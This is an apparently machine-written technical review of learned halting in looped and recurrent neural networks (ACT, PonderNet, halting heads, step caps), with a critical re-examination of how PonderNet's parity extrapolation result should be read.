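# Learned halting on inputs harder than the training distribution

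## How a network decides when to stop computing

Learned halting lets a neural network use more computation on some inputs than on others. The network repeatedly applies one block of computation to its internal state, and a small trained output determines when it stops. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes an early and influential version. The technique is appealing partly because a network trained on short problems might solve longer ones by running for longer. But the network also learns its stopping rule from short problems, so the rule may not work on longer ones.

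An ordinary network cannot decide when to stop computing. It is a stack of layers, each with its own learned weights, and an input passes through each layer once. The designer sets the number of layers, called the depth, before training. The transformer, the design behind current language models, accepts inputs of any length, but *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) points out that its depth usually stays the same. A longer text gives each layer more to process but does not add layers.

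*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve graph connectivity (whether a path joins two points in a network of links) for inputs of every size. A fixed depth can still be enough up to some size, and that size grows quickly with depth. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers suffice for graphs of up to 128 points, and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. Their impossibility result does not cover parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones), the usual test task in research on halting. The evidence that parity needs more steps is experimental. Graves's small network got almost 40% of parity questions wrong in a single pass, where guessing gets 50% wrong.

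Repeating a block removes the limit. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers again and again where an ordinary transformer would stack different ones. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, write one application, which counts here as one step, as

$$H^{(t)} = \mathrm{Block}\left(H^{(t-1)} + H^{(0)}\right)$$

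where $H^{(t)}$ is the internal state after step $t$ and $H^{(0)}$ is the encoded input. Adding $H^{(0)}$ each time keeps the original problem in view, though some designs leave this out. The weights inside the block are the same at every step, so the network gets deeper without getting bigger, and nothing in its construction rules out a hundredth step even if training never went past the twentieth.

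A designer can fix the number of steps or tie it to the length of the input. Fan and colleagues do the latter in training, using hand-built solutions that need $n$ steps for the parity of $n$ bits and $n+1$ steps for adding two $n$-digit numbers. That requires knowing in advance how the number of steps needed grows with the input, which a halting head does not require. A halting head is a small extra output, often a single layer, that reads the internal state after each step and produces a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the network is to stop there. *Universal Transformers* (2018) combined the shared block with learned halting in a transformer.

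### Two stopping rules

In Adaptive Computation Time, usually shortened to ACT, the outputs of the halting head are scores that accumulate. Write $h_n$ for the score at step $n$. The network stops at the first step $N$ where the running total comes close enough to 1:

$$N = \min\{n : h_1 + \dots + h_n \ge 1 - \varepsilon\}$$

Graves sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.01, which allows a network to stop after one step if its first score is high enough. The final answer is a weighted average of the answers at every step, $y = \sum_n p_n y_n$. Each weight $p_n$ equals the score $h_n$, except at the last step, where it equals the remainder $R = 1 - (h_1 + \dots + h_{N-1})$. Training minimises the error plus a penalty $\tau(N + R)$, where $\tau$ sets the penalty per step. Graves observes that without this penalty, the network tends to run for as long as it can. The step count $N$ changes only in whole numbers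 and provides no useful gradient, so in practice training treats $N$ as constant and reduces $R$.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, read the head's output differently. Their $\lambda_n$ is a conditional halt probability: the chance of stopping at step $n$, given that the network has not stopped before. The chance of stopping at exactly step $n$ is then

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j<n} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

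and the $p_n$ together form the halting distribution. If the network may take at most $N$ steps, step $N$ can receive whatever probability is left over. The training loss is

$$\sum_{n} p_n\, L(y, \hat{y}_n) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p \,\|\, p_G(\lambda_p)\right)$$

The first part of the loss is the error $L$ of the answer $\hat{y}_n$ at each step, weighted by the chance of stopping there. The second part measures how much the halting distribution differs from a geometric one, in which the chance of stopping is the same $\lambda_p$ at every step and the average run lasts $1/\lambda_p$ steps. This second part moves the network towards that average and keeps some probability on every step, so that training continues to include runs of different lengths.

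In a made-up example of both rules, the input is a bit string with odd parity, and the network may take at most three steps.

| Step | Output of halting head | Probability given to "odd" | ACT weight | PonderNet chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.60 (remainder) | 0.63 (left over) |

Under ACT, the running total goes 0.1, 0.4, 1.2 and passes 0.99 at step 3. The averaged answer is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.715, so the network correctly answers "odd". The penalty is 3.6 times $\tau$.

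PonderNet averages the errors at each step rather than the answers. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to "odd", which is 0.92, 0.80 and 0.11 for the three steps. Averaging these with the weights in the last column gives 0.37. A geometric prior with $\lambda_p = 0.5$ puts 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on the three steps. The distance between the weights and this prior is 0.44, which adds only 0.004 to the loss when multiplied by $\beta = 0.01$, the value Banino and colleagues used for parity.

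PonderNet produces a probability distribution over steps, so its users must also choose how to get from that distribution to a halt step, the number of steps after which the network stops on a given input. Banino and colleagues draw the step at random, so the network in the example would stop at step 1 or 2 in 37% of runs and wrongly answer "even". Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, stop once the accumulated probability reaches 0.2, which here happens at step 2, with the same wrong answer. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, wait until it reaches 0.5, which happens at step 3. Kuo and colleagues take the most probable step, which is also step 3. The same trained network can therefore be right or wrong on the same input depending on how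 the halt step is chosen, and step counts from different papers are not directly comparable. Papers also summarize halt steps differently when a network halts separately for each token (each symbol of the text). Ibrahimli and colleagues report the largest halt step among the digits of the answer, while Moosa and colleagues report the mean over the answer.

Both rules are still in use. *Ouro*, a looped language model from 2025, has an exit gate that *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) places in the same family. The gate stops computation at the first step where the accumulated exit probability reaches a chosen threshold. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) trains ACT and PonderNet-style heads side by side. Neither rule has replaced the use of a fixed number of steps, partly because ACT is quite sensitive to the time penalty $\tau$, as Graves had already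 found. *LT2* (2026), which uses a fixed number of steps for this reason, reports that small changes in the penalty can switch a model from stopping after one step on every token to always running to the limit, or the reverse.

A stopping rule also shapes what the repeated block learns. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the halting mechanism determines which depths receive supervision during training. In the PonderNet loss, for example, the error at step $n$ is weighted by $p_n$, so it hardly counts when $p_n$ is close to zero. If every training problem halts by step 10, the block has had almost no direct training in producing a good answer at step 30, which a harder problem may need.

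The last setting is the step cap, the largest number of steps the network may take. Researchers set it separately for training and testing. Kuo and colleagues train with a cap of 20 and let their learned stopping rule run for up to 30 steps in tests. Ibrahimli and colleagues, in their middle experiment, train with a cap of 40 and test with a cap of 120. If the test cap is too low, a network can look unable to extend its computation when it has only reached the cap, so the cap is worth checking before interpreting a flat step count.

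### What makes an input harder

In this section, a harder input is one that lies beyond the training range on a stated scale. For parity, the scale is the number of bits. Banino and colleagues trained on 1 to 48 bits and tested on 49 to 96. For addition, it is the number of digits, and Kuo and colleagues trained on fewer than 20 and tested on 20 to 60. Other experiments use the number of operations in an arithmetic expression, the number of points in a graph or the size of a maze. Graves trained and tested his parity networks on the same range, 1 to 64 bits, so the increase in steps he found with more bits shows adaptation only within the training range.

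These scales measure size, which is an imperfect measure of how many steps must happen in sequence. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*. A short logic puzzle can take a great deal more reasoning than a long run of one repeated letter, which takes almost none. A graph with the same number of points can also require a longer search if the points are arranged so that the path between them is longer.

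Even when longer inputs need more steps, how many more depends on the method. The parity solution of Fan and colleagues handles one bit per step, so doubling the input length doubles the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a looped transformer can solve parity, and every other problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Doubling the length then adds only a small constant number of steps. Graves suspected that his own networks fell somewhere in between, with each step handling a chunk of bits and later steps combining the results. A halting step that grows more slowly than the input therefore doesn't by itself show that the network has failed, so its answers need to be checked too.

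### Four things that can happen

Learned halting is meant to let a network run for more steps on harder inputs and still answer correctly, and it can work. Ibrahimli and colleagues trained a network to add numbers of up to 20 digits. It used more steps for longer answers and stayed above 99% accuracy up to 34 digits. Banino and colleagues report the same pattern for parity.

A network can also take more steps on larger inputs and still get them wrong. Moosa and colleagues trained looped transformers on 23 textbook algorithm tasks, such as sorting and finding shortest paths, at a sparse selection of input sizes. The networks spent more steps on larger inputs, but accuracy dropped sharply at sizes missing from training. The cap of six steps is a poor explanation for this drop, because accuracy also fell at sizes between those in the training set, where the networks failed on smaller problems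 than ones they could solve. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned separate solutions for particular sizes.

The halt step can also stay about where it was in training. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a Universal Transformer with ACT on graph reachability, the task of telling whether one point can be reached from another. Its step count barely grew as harder graphs required more depth, and its accuracy fell to chance from eight links onward. Such failures can sometimes have causes other than the stopping rule. Moosa and colleagues also tested a language model on school mathematics problems with zero, one or two added clauses. In one version of the model, the average number of steps stayed flat (6.06, 6.00, 5.98) while accuracy fell from 45.7% to 24.1% to 5.8%. A version that always ran eight steps scored 46.3%, 23.5% and 5.8%. Running eight steps would have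 made almost no difference, so stopping at six was probably not the main cause of the errors on the longer problems.

Finally, the network can halt prematurely, stopping on a wrong answer when a few more steps would have given the right one. The made-up parity network does this whenever it stops at step 2. Premature halting can occur whether the halt step stays flat or grows too slowly, so an experimenter can't detect it from the step count alone. The experimenter has to override the stopping rule and read the answer at later steps, a procedure called forced exit. Kuo and colleagues do something similar when they compare oracle accuracy, measured at the best step for each input, chosen with knowledge of the right answer, with policy accuracy, measured at the step the stopping rule picks. A gap between the two can mean that the rule missed right answers, but it doesn't show whether the rule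 stopped too early or too late.

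## What determines the step count on an unfamiliar input

A network applies the same stopping rule to harder inputs as to familiar ones. The rule's formulas alone set some limits on the halt step. Within those limits, the halt step depends on what the halting head learned to respond to, which training on short problems may not determine.

### How long a run can last

ACT scores only add up. If the score never falls below some floor $f$, the running total after $n$ steps is at least $nf$, so the network stops at a step

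$$N \le \left\lceil \frac{1-\varepsilon}{f} \right\rceil$$

With a floor of $f = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the maximum is $(1 - \varepsilon)/f = 9.9$, rounded up to 10 steps, however hard the input is. A floor of 0.05 allows up to 20 steps, and a floor of 0.01 allows up to 99.

Some networks must have such a floor. One is the parity network that Graves trained, which has 128 internal units with values between −1 and 1. Its halting score is a weighted sum of those values plus a constant, passed through a sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Because the values are bounded, the sum has a minimum, so the score has a floor above zero. If the minimum is −2.2, the floor is about 0.1 and the ceiling is 10 steps. If it is −7, the floor is about 0.0009 and the ceiling is over a thousand steps, too high to matter.

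The harder problem also needs lower scores along the way. The first 19 scores must average less than 0.052 for the network to reach step 20, and the first 39 must average less than 0.025 for it to reach step 40. Training on problems that end by step 20 does not specifically push the scores that low. Small scores also affect the answer, because ACT averages over steps. Suppose the score stays at 0.01 while the network is working and jumps close to 1 when the answer is ready. The unfinished answers then get 19% of the weight in a 20-step run and 39% in a 40-step run.

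PonderNet has no running total of scores that must reach 1, so a run that draws its halt step at random has no strict ceiling unless someone sets a cap. Long runs are still very unlikely if the conditional halt probability doesn't fall. At a constant 0.2, the average run lasts 5 steps. The chance of still running after $n$ steps is $0.8^n$, which drops below 5% at step 14, and only about one run in 6,000 reaches step 40. For an even chance of reaching step 40, the probability would have to stay at about 1.8% for the first 39 steps, while an even chance of reaching step 20 would take about 3.6% for the first 19.

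A cap directly limits the step count. Graves used a cap of 100, but his networks learned to stop far below it, so it mainly prevented very long runs early in training. Other caps are much lower. Ouro is capped at four loops, and Moosa and colleagues allow six steps on most tasks and 14 on modular arithmetic.

Kuo and colleagues point out that in a PonderNet-style model, changing the cap at test time only changes which step receives the leftover probability. This can still change the average step count a lot. A head that ignores the input and has a constant conditional halt probability of 0.02 averages 17 steps under a cap of 20 and 46 under a cap of 120. An experimenter who raised the cap together with the problem size could mistake the increase in steps for adaptation.

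Besides their 20-digit addition network, Ibrahimli and colleagues trained networks on up to 10 and up to 40 digits. They tested the 10-digit network with a cap of 60 steps, up from 50 in training, and the 40-digit network with a cap of 200, up from 55. Kuo and colleagues' test cap of 30 is tight by comparison, because their numbers had up to 60 digits. Under that cap, a network that needed one step per digit would fail beyond 30 digits regardless of its halting head.

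The training cap affects accuracy because it limits the depths at which the block is trained. When Kuo and colleagues raised the cap from 5 to 10, oracle accuracy on 20 to 60 digits rose from 26.3% to 48.7%. Caps of 15 and 20 gave 45.8% and 45.0%, so raising it beyond 10 brought no further gain.

### The pull towards short runs

The time penalty in ACT pushes every score before the last one upwards by the same amount, $\tau$, on every training input. Only an improvement in the later answers can outweigh that push. PonderNet's prior is less direct. Moosa and colleagues use a prior in which each further step is less likely by a factor $b$, and they split its penalty into two parts:

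$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -H(q) + (\log b)\,\mathbb{E}_q[d] + \text{constant}$$

Here $q$ is the halting distribution, $H(q)$ measures how spread out it is, and $\mathbb{E}_q[d]$ is the expected number of steps. The prior therefore adds a fixed penalty per step and lowers the loss when probability is spread over several steps. In the 20-digit experiment of Ibrahimli and colleagues, the penalty is about 0.003 per step, which is small compared with the loss from a wrong digit. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) instead describes a penalty on the expected number of steps as a fraction of the range the cap allows, so the penalty per step is smaller when the cap is higher.

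A network's step count can differ widely from the mean of its prior. Banino and colleagues used a prior with a mean of ten steps on parity, and the network settled at about three. A prior can also be too weak to hold the step count down. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, a model trained with a weak prior averaging about three steps moved well past that average during training. With a prior a hundred times stronger, the head halted at practically the same depth for every token. The penalty compares every input's halting distribution with the same fixed distribution, so a strong prior discourages differences between inputs as well as long runs.

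These penalties apply only during training. They influence the step count on a harder test input through the weights they helped shape, including the halting head's learned criterion for stopping.

### What the head could have learned

A halting head could respond to elapsed time, to the size of the input, or to whether the answer is ready. These are often correlated in training. Kuo and colleagues attribute much of the instability of looped transformers on longer inputs to one such correlation, between the length of a training sequence and its number of steps.

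Suppose a hypothetical network is trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits. Its block finishes one digit per step and doesn't change finished digits. On longer numbers, each digit after the twentieth takes 1.25 steps, so a 40-digit sum is ready at step 45. The table shows when three different heads would stop this network, with a test cap of 120 steps.

| What the head responds to | Halt step, 10 digits | Halt step, 20 digits | Halt step, 40 digits | Digits finished, out of 40 |
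|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: stop at step 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Input size: one step per digit | 10 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Answer readiness | 10 | 20 | 45 | 40 |

All three heads answer every training problem correctly, so they have the same training error. The step penalty slightly disfavors the clock. If the training lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 20 digits, the clock takes an average of 9.5 unnecessary steps per problem, which adds about 0.03 to the loss at a penalty of 0.003 per step. A strong prior could reverse that preference because the clock stops at the same step on every input.

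On 40 digits, the clock and the size rule both halt too early, but the size rule's error is harder to detect. Its halt step doubles when the input doubles, which looks like successful adaptation, and it stops only five steps too soon. If the test were capped at 30 steps, the size rule and the readiness rule would both stop at step 30 with 28 digits finished, so the experiment couldn't distinguish them.

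The table applies only if each signal keeps working on longer inputs, which may not be the case. A head trained on at most 20 digits might respond to 40 as if there were 20, and the size rule would then behave like the clock. If the block gets stuck, a perfect readiness detector runs to the cap, while an imperfect one may stop on an answer that has settled but is wrong.

The way the head reads the state can also weaken a readiness signal. In the design of Kuo and colleagues, the head receives an average of the states at all positions. One unfinished digit makes up 5% of the average when there are 20 digits, but only 2.5% when there are 40. A head that learned to stop when about 95% of the average looks finished would stop with one digit unfinished in training and two in the test. A head that does track readiness could therefore leave more digits unfinished as inputs grow, though Kuo and colleagues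 don't report this happening.

Heads can also combine signals. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* adds to Ouro a trained probe that predicts, after each loop, whether the model's current answer will stay the same through all the remaining loops. The probe's inputs include the model's confidence, the length of the question and the accumulated output of Ouro's own gate, and each loop has a separate version of the probe, so it can combine readiness, size and elapsed time. On Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations that wasn't used to develop the probe, it stopped early on most questions and lost 3.3 percentage points of accuracy compared with running all four loops. Ouro's own gate stayed within the study's limit of one point. Although the probe was trained to predict whether an answer had settled, not whether it was correct, the failure here was one of transfer, because the same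 probe had lost no more than one point on each of the three main benchmarks.

A network's design can rule out some signals or make them harder to use. Moosa and colleagues compare two heads. One sets the number of steps before the repeated block starts, so the number can depend on the input's size and structure but not on whether an answer is ready. The other reads the state after every step and could use any of the three signals. The addition networks of Ibrahimli and colleagues receive no step number or position labels, so a clock or digit count would have to develop inside the state. Their halting probability rises after each digit becomes readable, which fits a readiness signal.

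An experimenter has to vary the candidate signals separately to find out which one a head uses. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) studies small networks that repeat a sequence a stated number of times and then stop. These networks halt their output rather than an internal loop, but the same requirement applies. The paper describes the stopping signal as two nested counts, $n$ for copies and $p$ for the position within a copy. All its sequences have the same length $L$, so the number of remaining steps is always $nL - p$, and a single countdown would fit the results equally well. Varying the sequence length separately from the number of copies would distinguish the two explanations.

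For addition, one could compare sums of the same length that need different amounts of work, for example by filling half of a 40-digit number with zeros or changing how far a carry travels. A readiness rule would halt earlier on the sums that the block finishes sooner, whereas a size rule would halt at the same step on all of them. To test for a clock, one could start the network from a partly computed state and check whether it still runs for its usual number of steps.

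### States that training never reached

Even a head that learned the right signal has to detect it in unfamiliar states. If a network was trained with a cap of 20 steps and a 40-digit problem needs 45, the head has to extrapolate at each of the last 25. The earlier states may also be unfamiliar, even at the first step, because the input is longer than any in training.

Below the training cap, steps that the network rarely reaches give the head little training, just as they do the block. Let $S_{n-1}$ be the chance that the network is still running before step $n$. Differentiating the error part of the PonderNet loss with respect to the conditional halt probability gives

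$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda_n}\sum_k p_k L_k = S_{n-1}\left(L_n - \bar{L}_{>n}\right)$$

where $\bar{L}_{>n}$ is the expected error if the network continues past step $n$. The bracket is what one would hope for, since it raises the chance of stopping when the current answer is better than what would follow. But the factor in front shrinks as stopping earlier becomes more likely. With a constant halt probability of 0.2, it is down to 1.4% by step 20. Banino and colleagues also describe a way of setting the training cap at the first step where the accumulated halting probability passes 95%. For this head that is step 14, so training would compute nothing beyond it.

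ACT gives the head even less information. Training doesn't evaluate any steps after the network stops, and in Graves's formulas the score at the last step has zero gradient. The head learns from the earlier steps, where training raises or lowers the scores depending on whether the later answers justified the extra steps.

On an unfamiliar input, the head's output depends on how the state behaves. If the state stops changing, the head's output does too. For example, if the conditional halt probability settles at 0.2, the run lasts five more steps on average from then on, regardless of how many more the problem needs. If the state keeps drifting, the head's weighted sum may drift with it, and the halt probability can move towards 0 or 1 for reasons unrelated to the answer.

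There is some direct evidence that a trained output can fail just past the depths it was trained on. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* reports on small language models without halting heads, each trained with a fixed number of steps. A model trained at three steps had a prediction error of 1.22 bits per byte at three steps, 1.32 at four and 1.39 at five. The first extra step raised the error by about 40% of the difference between the study's smallest and largest looped models, which have 140 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A model of the same size as the first, trained to predict from the state after every step up to eight, had an error of 1.23 at three steps and 1.22 at eight, so the extra steps alone did not cause the failure. The layers that failed in the first model produce predictions rather than halting decisions, but a halting head reads the same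 kind of state and has no obvious protection from the same problem.

### One head, several halt steps

The rule that turns the head's output into a halt step can also behave differently on harder inputs. Suppose the made-up addition network has a head that perfectly detects when the answer is ready. Its conditional halt probability is 0.01 at every step before then and 0.6 from then on. As before, the answer becomes ready at step 20 for 20 digits and at step 45 for 40 digits.

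| Rule for choosing the halt step | 20 digits | 40 digits, cap 120 | 40 digits, cap 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw at random | too early in 17% of runs | too early in 36% of runs | always too early |
| Accumulated probability reaches 0.2 | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| Accumulated probability reaches 0.5 | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Accumulated probability reaches 0.9 | 22 | 47 | 30 |
| Most probable step | 20 | 45 | 30 |

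On 20 digits, the four deterministic rules stop within two steps of each other and all give the right answer. On 40 digits with a high cap, the threshold of 0.2 stops the network 22 steps too early, even though the head correctly assigns a low halting probability to each step before the answer is ready. These small probabilities add up to 17% after 19 steps, just under the threshold, and 21% after 23 steps. A low threshold can therefore work on every training problem and still limit the number of steps on harder ones, separately from the cap.

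This threshold works well in the addition networks of Ibrahimli and colleagues, but it requires very low halt probabilities while the network is still working. For the network to get past step 39, a constant conditional halt probability would have to be below about 0.6%.

Choosing the most probable step avoids this accumulation, but raising the cap can then make the network stop much earlier. If the conditional halt probability is always 0.2, step 1 has a probability of 20%, the highest of any step before the last, and the last step gets whatever probability remains. With a cap of 8, the remainder is 21%, so the network runs for 8 steps. With a cap of 9, it is 17%, so the network stops after 1.

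Even on familiar kinds of text, a trained model's step count can depend heavily on the halting rule. One 140-million-parameter model in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* has a halting distribution that averages 3.8 steps out of a possible eight. Its tokens run for an average of 3.0 steps with a threshold of 0.5, 7.0 with 0.8, and 7.9 with 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, a token always runs to the cap if more than 10% of the probability lies on the last step, even if the distribution's average is low. Ouro's larger model, with 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, runs for 2.4 steps at a threshold of 0.05, 3.6 at 0.5, and almost exactly 4 at 0.9.

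Developers usually choose the threshold on familiar data. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* compares two ways of choosing it. One accepts any setting that loses at most one percentage point of accuracy on the development questions. The other also requires a statistical upper estimate of the loss to stay within one point. Ouro's own gate saved more computation than the trained probe under the looser requirement, but less under the stricter one. The settings chosen under the looser requirement lost more than one point on most of the benchmarks when tested on new questions from the same benchmarks, even though these were no harder.

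## Step counts on longer parity problems

Graves used parity, whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, to show that a halting head can respond to difficulty. In an influential test, Banino and colleagues ran a network on parity problems harder than those in its training range. The network answered almost all of them correctly and ran for about five steps, compared with about three in an easier experiment. The difference in step counts is weaker evidence of adaptive halting than it looks, mainly because the two counts come from different networks.

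### Why researchers use parity

A program can solve parity with one bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a one. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this takes time proportional to the length of the string, and that no sequential method can be faster because every such method has to read every bit.

Learning parity from examples is much harder. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so the strings most similar to a given string all have the opposite parity. In *Parity* (1995), Thornton noted that leading learning methods, including backpropagation, which is still used to train neural networks, could not generalize from an incomplete set of examples. The task is still hard for transformers. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), they handled longer strings well on counting and majority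 tasks but did markedly worse on a version of parity.

Parity is also useful for studying halting because stopping slightly too early hurts accuracy as much as stopping at once. A network that has taken account of 63 out of 64 random bits can do no better than guess the parity. An addition network, by contrast, still gets most of the digits right if it stops one digit too early.

### Graves's experiment

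Graves gave his network the whole problem at once, as a list of 64 numbers. A random number of positions, from 1 to 64, held the bits of the problem, each written as 1 or −1, where −1 represents a zero bit. The unused positions held 0. The network had to tell whether the number of 1s was odd. The task would have been trivial for a recurrent network that read the bits one at a time. Because this network received them all together, it had to find its own way of dividing the work into steps.

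He trained 20 networks at each of many values of the time penalty $\tau$. With penalties of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. The step counts depended strongly on the penalty:

- With very high penalties, the step count stayed roughly constant as the number of bits grew, and errors rose sharply.
- With intermediate penalties, the step count grew roughly in proportion to the number of bits. The growth was generally steeper when the penalty was lower.
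- With some of the lowest penalties, the step count jumped after about 32 bits, which Graves took as a sign of an inefficient method.

Even the best networks made somewhat more errors on inputs with more bits, and none of these inputs went beyond the training range.

A replication by Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, casts some doubt on how much the adaptive part contributed. They trained the same kind of network with and without ACT and counted the task as solved at 98% accuracy. ACT solved it at three of the four penalties they tried, with an average of 1.81 to 2.04 steps. A network with two fixed steps also solved it, after 22,000 training updates compared with 53,000 for the fastest ACT network. Networks with three, five and eight fixed steps solved it too.

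Two steps may sound too few for 64 bits, but each step updates 128 units at once. In the first step, 64 of the units can each detect whether one position holds a 1. In the second, the same units can act as a counter, with unit $k$ switching on if at least $k$ detectors fired. If $c$ is the number of 1s and $u_k$ is 1 when unit $k$ is on and 0 otherwise, the output only has to compute

$$u_1 - u_2 + u_3 - u_4 + \dots = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \text{ is odd} \\ 0 & \text{if } c \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

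It is unknown whether the trained networks did anything like this. But the construction shows that a network of this size needs no more steps for 64 bits than for 10, so a rising step count reflects the method the network happened to learn. The construction would also fit 96 positions, although training on only small counts would do little to set up the units for large counts correctly.

### PonderNet on harder inputs

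Banino and colleagues kept the 128-unit design and ran two parity experiments. The first repeated Graves's set-up. The second used longer vectors and tested only on inputs with more bits than any in training.

| | Ordinary test | Test on harder inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in the vector | 64 | 96 |
| Bits per input in training | 1 to 64 | 1 to 48 |
| Bits per input in testing | 1 to 64 | 49 to 96 |
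| PonderNet's average steps in testing | about 3 | about 5 |

On the harder inputs, PonderNet had almost perfect accuracy across ten random seeds, while ACT stayed at chance. Banino and colleagues conclude that PonderNet increased its number of computation steps to match the harder task.

PonderNet's accuracy was high, so it must rarely have halted too early on these inputs. It draws its halt step at random, so high accuracy requires the answer to be right at every step where the network is at all likely to stop. If accuracy were 99%, for example, at most about 2% of runs could have stopped while the answer still had only a 50% chance of being right.

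The step counts are harder to interpret because the network that took five steps had a wider input and a narrower training range than the one that took three. To show adaptation, we would need the 96-position network's step count on its own easy inputs, those with 1 to 48 bits, which Banino and colleagues don't report. The network adapted if it took three steps on easy inputs and five on hard ones, but if it took five on both, it had learned a five-step method and the constant step count would not have hurt its performance.

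The prior might also account for some of the difference. The appendix describes sampling ten values of the prior's stopping probability $\lambda_p$ evenly between 0 and 1. The clearest report of three steps is for runs with $\lambda_p = 0.1$, but the paper doesn't give the value used in the test on harder inputs. In the ordinary test, PonderNet worked with most priors and failed only at 0.9, where the prior's mean is little more than one step. But that result is about accuracy, and a different prior could still change the average number of steps by one or two.

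It is also unclear whether the extra steps were necessary. Forcing the network to answer the harder inputs at step 3 would settle this. If those answers were already right, the last two steps were unnecessary. It would also be useful to compare it with a network that always takes five steps, since Fojo and colleagues found a fixed number of steps sufficient within the training range.

Five steps are too few for the network to have worked through the input bit by bit, which would take at least 49 steps on the easiest test input. They are also too few for merging neighboring bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which would take seven steps for 96 bits. A five-step solution has to combine more than two pieces at a time, which fits Graves's guess that his networks worked in chunks.

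### Whether five steps went beyond training

The network probably did not run for longer in the test than it had in training, which makes the test less impressive. The appendix gives a cap of 20 steps for both PonderNet and ACT on parity. PonderNet's loss includes the answer at every step up to the cap, so step 5 would have received direct training.

The main text instead sets the training cap at the step where the accumulated halting probability passes 95%. A network that stops with probability 1/3 at every step averages three steps, and this rule would give it a cap of eight, still above five. But if a network put nearly all its halting probability on step 3, the rule would end training runs there, and the network would not have been trained at step 5. The appendix's fixed cap describes the parity experiment more specifically, and the prior also discourages such a concentrated distribution.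 The network therefore probably handled harder inputs at depths it had already reached in training, rather than by continuing the computation past its training depth.

### The failure of ACT

ACT also had trouble in the ordinary test, so its stopping rule may not be to blame for its failure on longer problems, even though the two methods used the same recurrent network. Banino and colleagues found that ACT solved the ordinary task at only a few values of the time penalty, and that results varied greatly between seeds even at those values. They tried zero and a sample of values from 0.0002 to 0.02, all within the range where Graves's networks averaged less than 5% error. Fojo and colleagues also had success at several penalties in this range. The replications used a different learning rate from Graves's original, and Banino and colleagues capped the steps at 20 instead of 100, but neither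 change obviously explains the discrepancy.

An ACT network that scores at chance on 49 to 96 bits may never have learned the problems with 1 to 48 bits. It may also have learned them with a block that fails on more bits, or it may have halted too soon on the longer problems. Accuracy on the training range would help test the first explanation, and forced exits could help separate the other two. Without those measurements, the result shows that ACT as a whole failed here but gives little evidence about its halting head.

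### What "longer" means in this test

The description of the harder test is ambiguous enough that a reader on the statistics forum Cross Validated asked how the extrapolation variant of the parity problem is defined. The description mentions vectors of 96 elements and training on "integers ranging from 1 to 48 elements". This could mean that training problems come from the first half of the vector and test problems from the second, in which case a test problem could be shorter than a training problem. It could also mean that the strings have 1 to 48 bits in training and 49 to 96 in testing.

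The reader emailed the authors and posted the reply. As far as the respondent could recall, the vector always had 96 positions, and only the number of 1s and −1s changed. The respondent didn't explicitly say where in the vector those entries could fall. Graves placed them at random, and Banino and colleagues say they took the task from him, so the entries could presumably fall anywhere.

The placement of the training bits matters a great deal because every position has its own input weights. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so if a position always holds 0 in training, the error never changes its weights. If the training bits had occupied only the first 48 positions, half of each test problem would have passed through weights still at their random starting values, and almost perfect accuracy would be very hard to explain. If the bits can fall anywhere,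 every weight gets trained and the test only fills more of the vector at once.

The test therefore varies the number of nonzero entries in a vector while keeping its length fixed. This is still extrapolation, even counting only the 1s. If 1 and −1 are equally likely, a training input contains about 12 of them on average and a test input about 36, and fewer than one training input in 10,000 would have 36 or more. But the network never has to handle a position it hasn't seen, a difficulty that tests of length generalization usually add. For example, *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) includes parity among fifteen standard tasks and tests on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. PonderNet's result shouldn't be assumed to hold on tests of that kind, and most of the strings in this one would be too long for a fixed 96-position input layer.

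Later descriptions have made PonderNet's test even less clear. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) describes it as extrapolation on prefix sums. In that related task, a network gives the running parity at every position, whereas PonderNet gave one answer for the whole vector.

### Replications and more recent results

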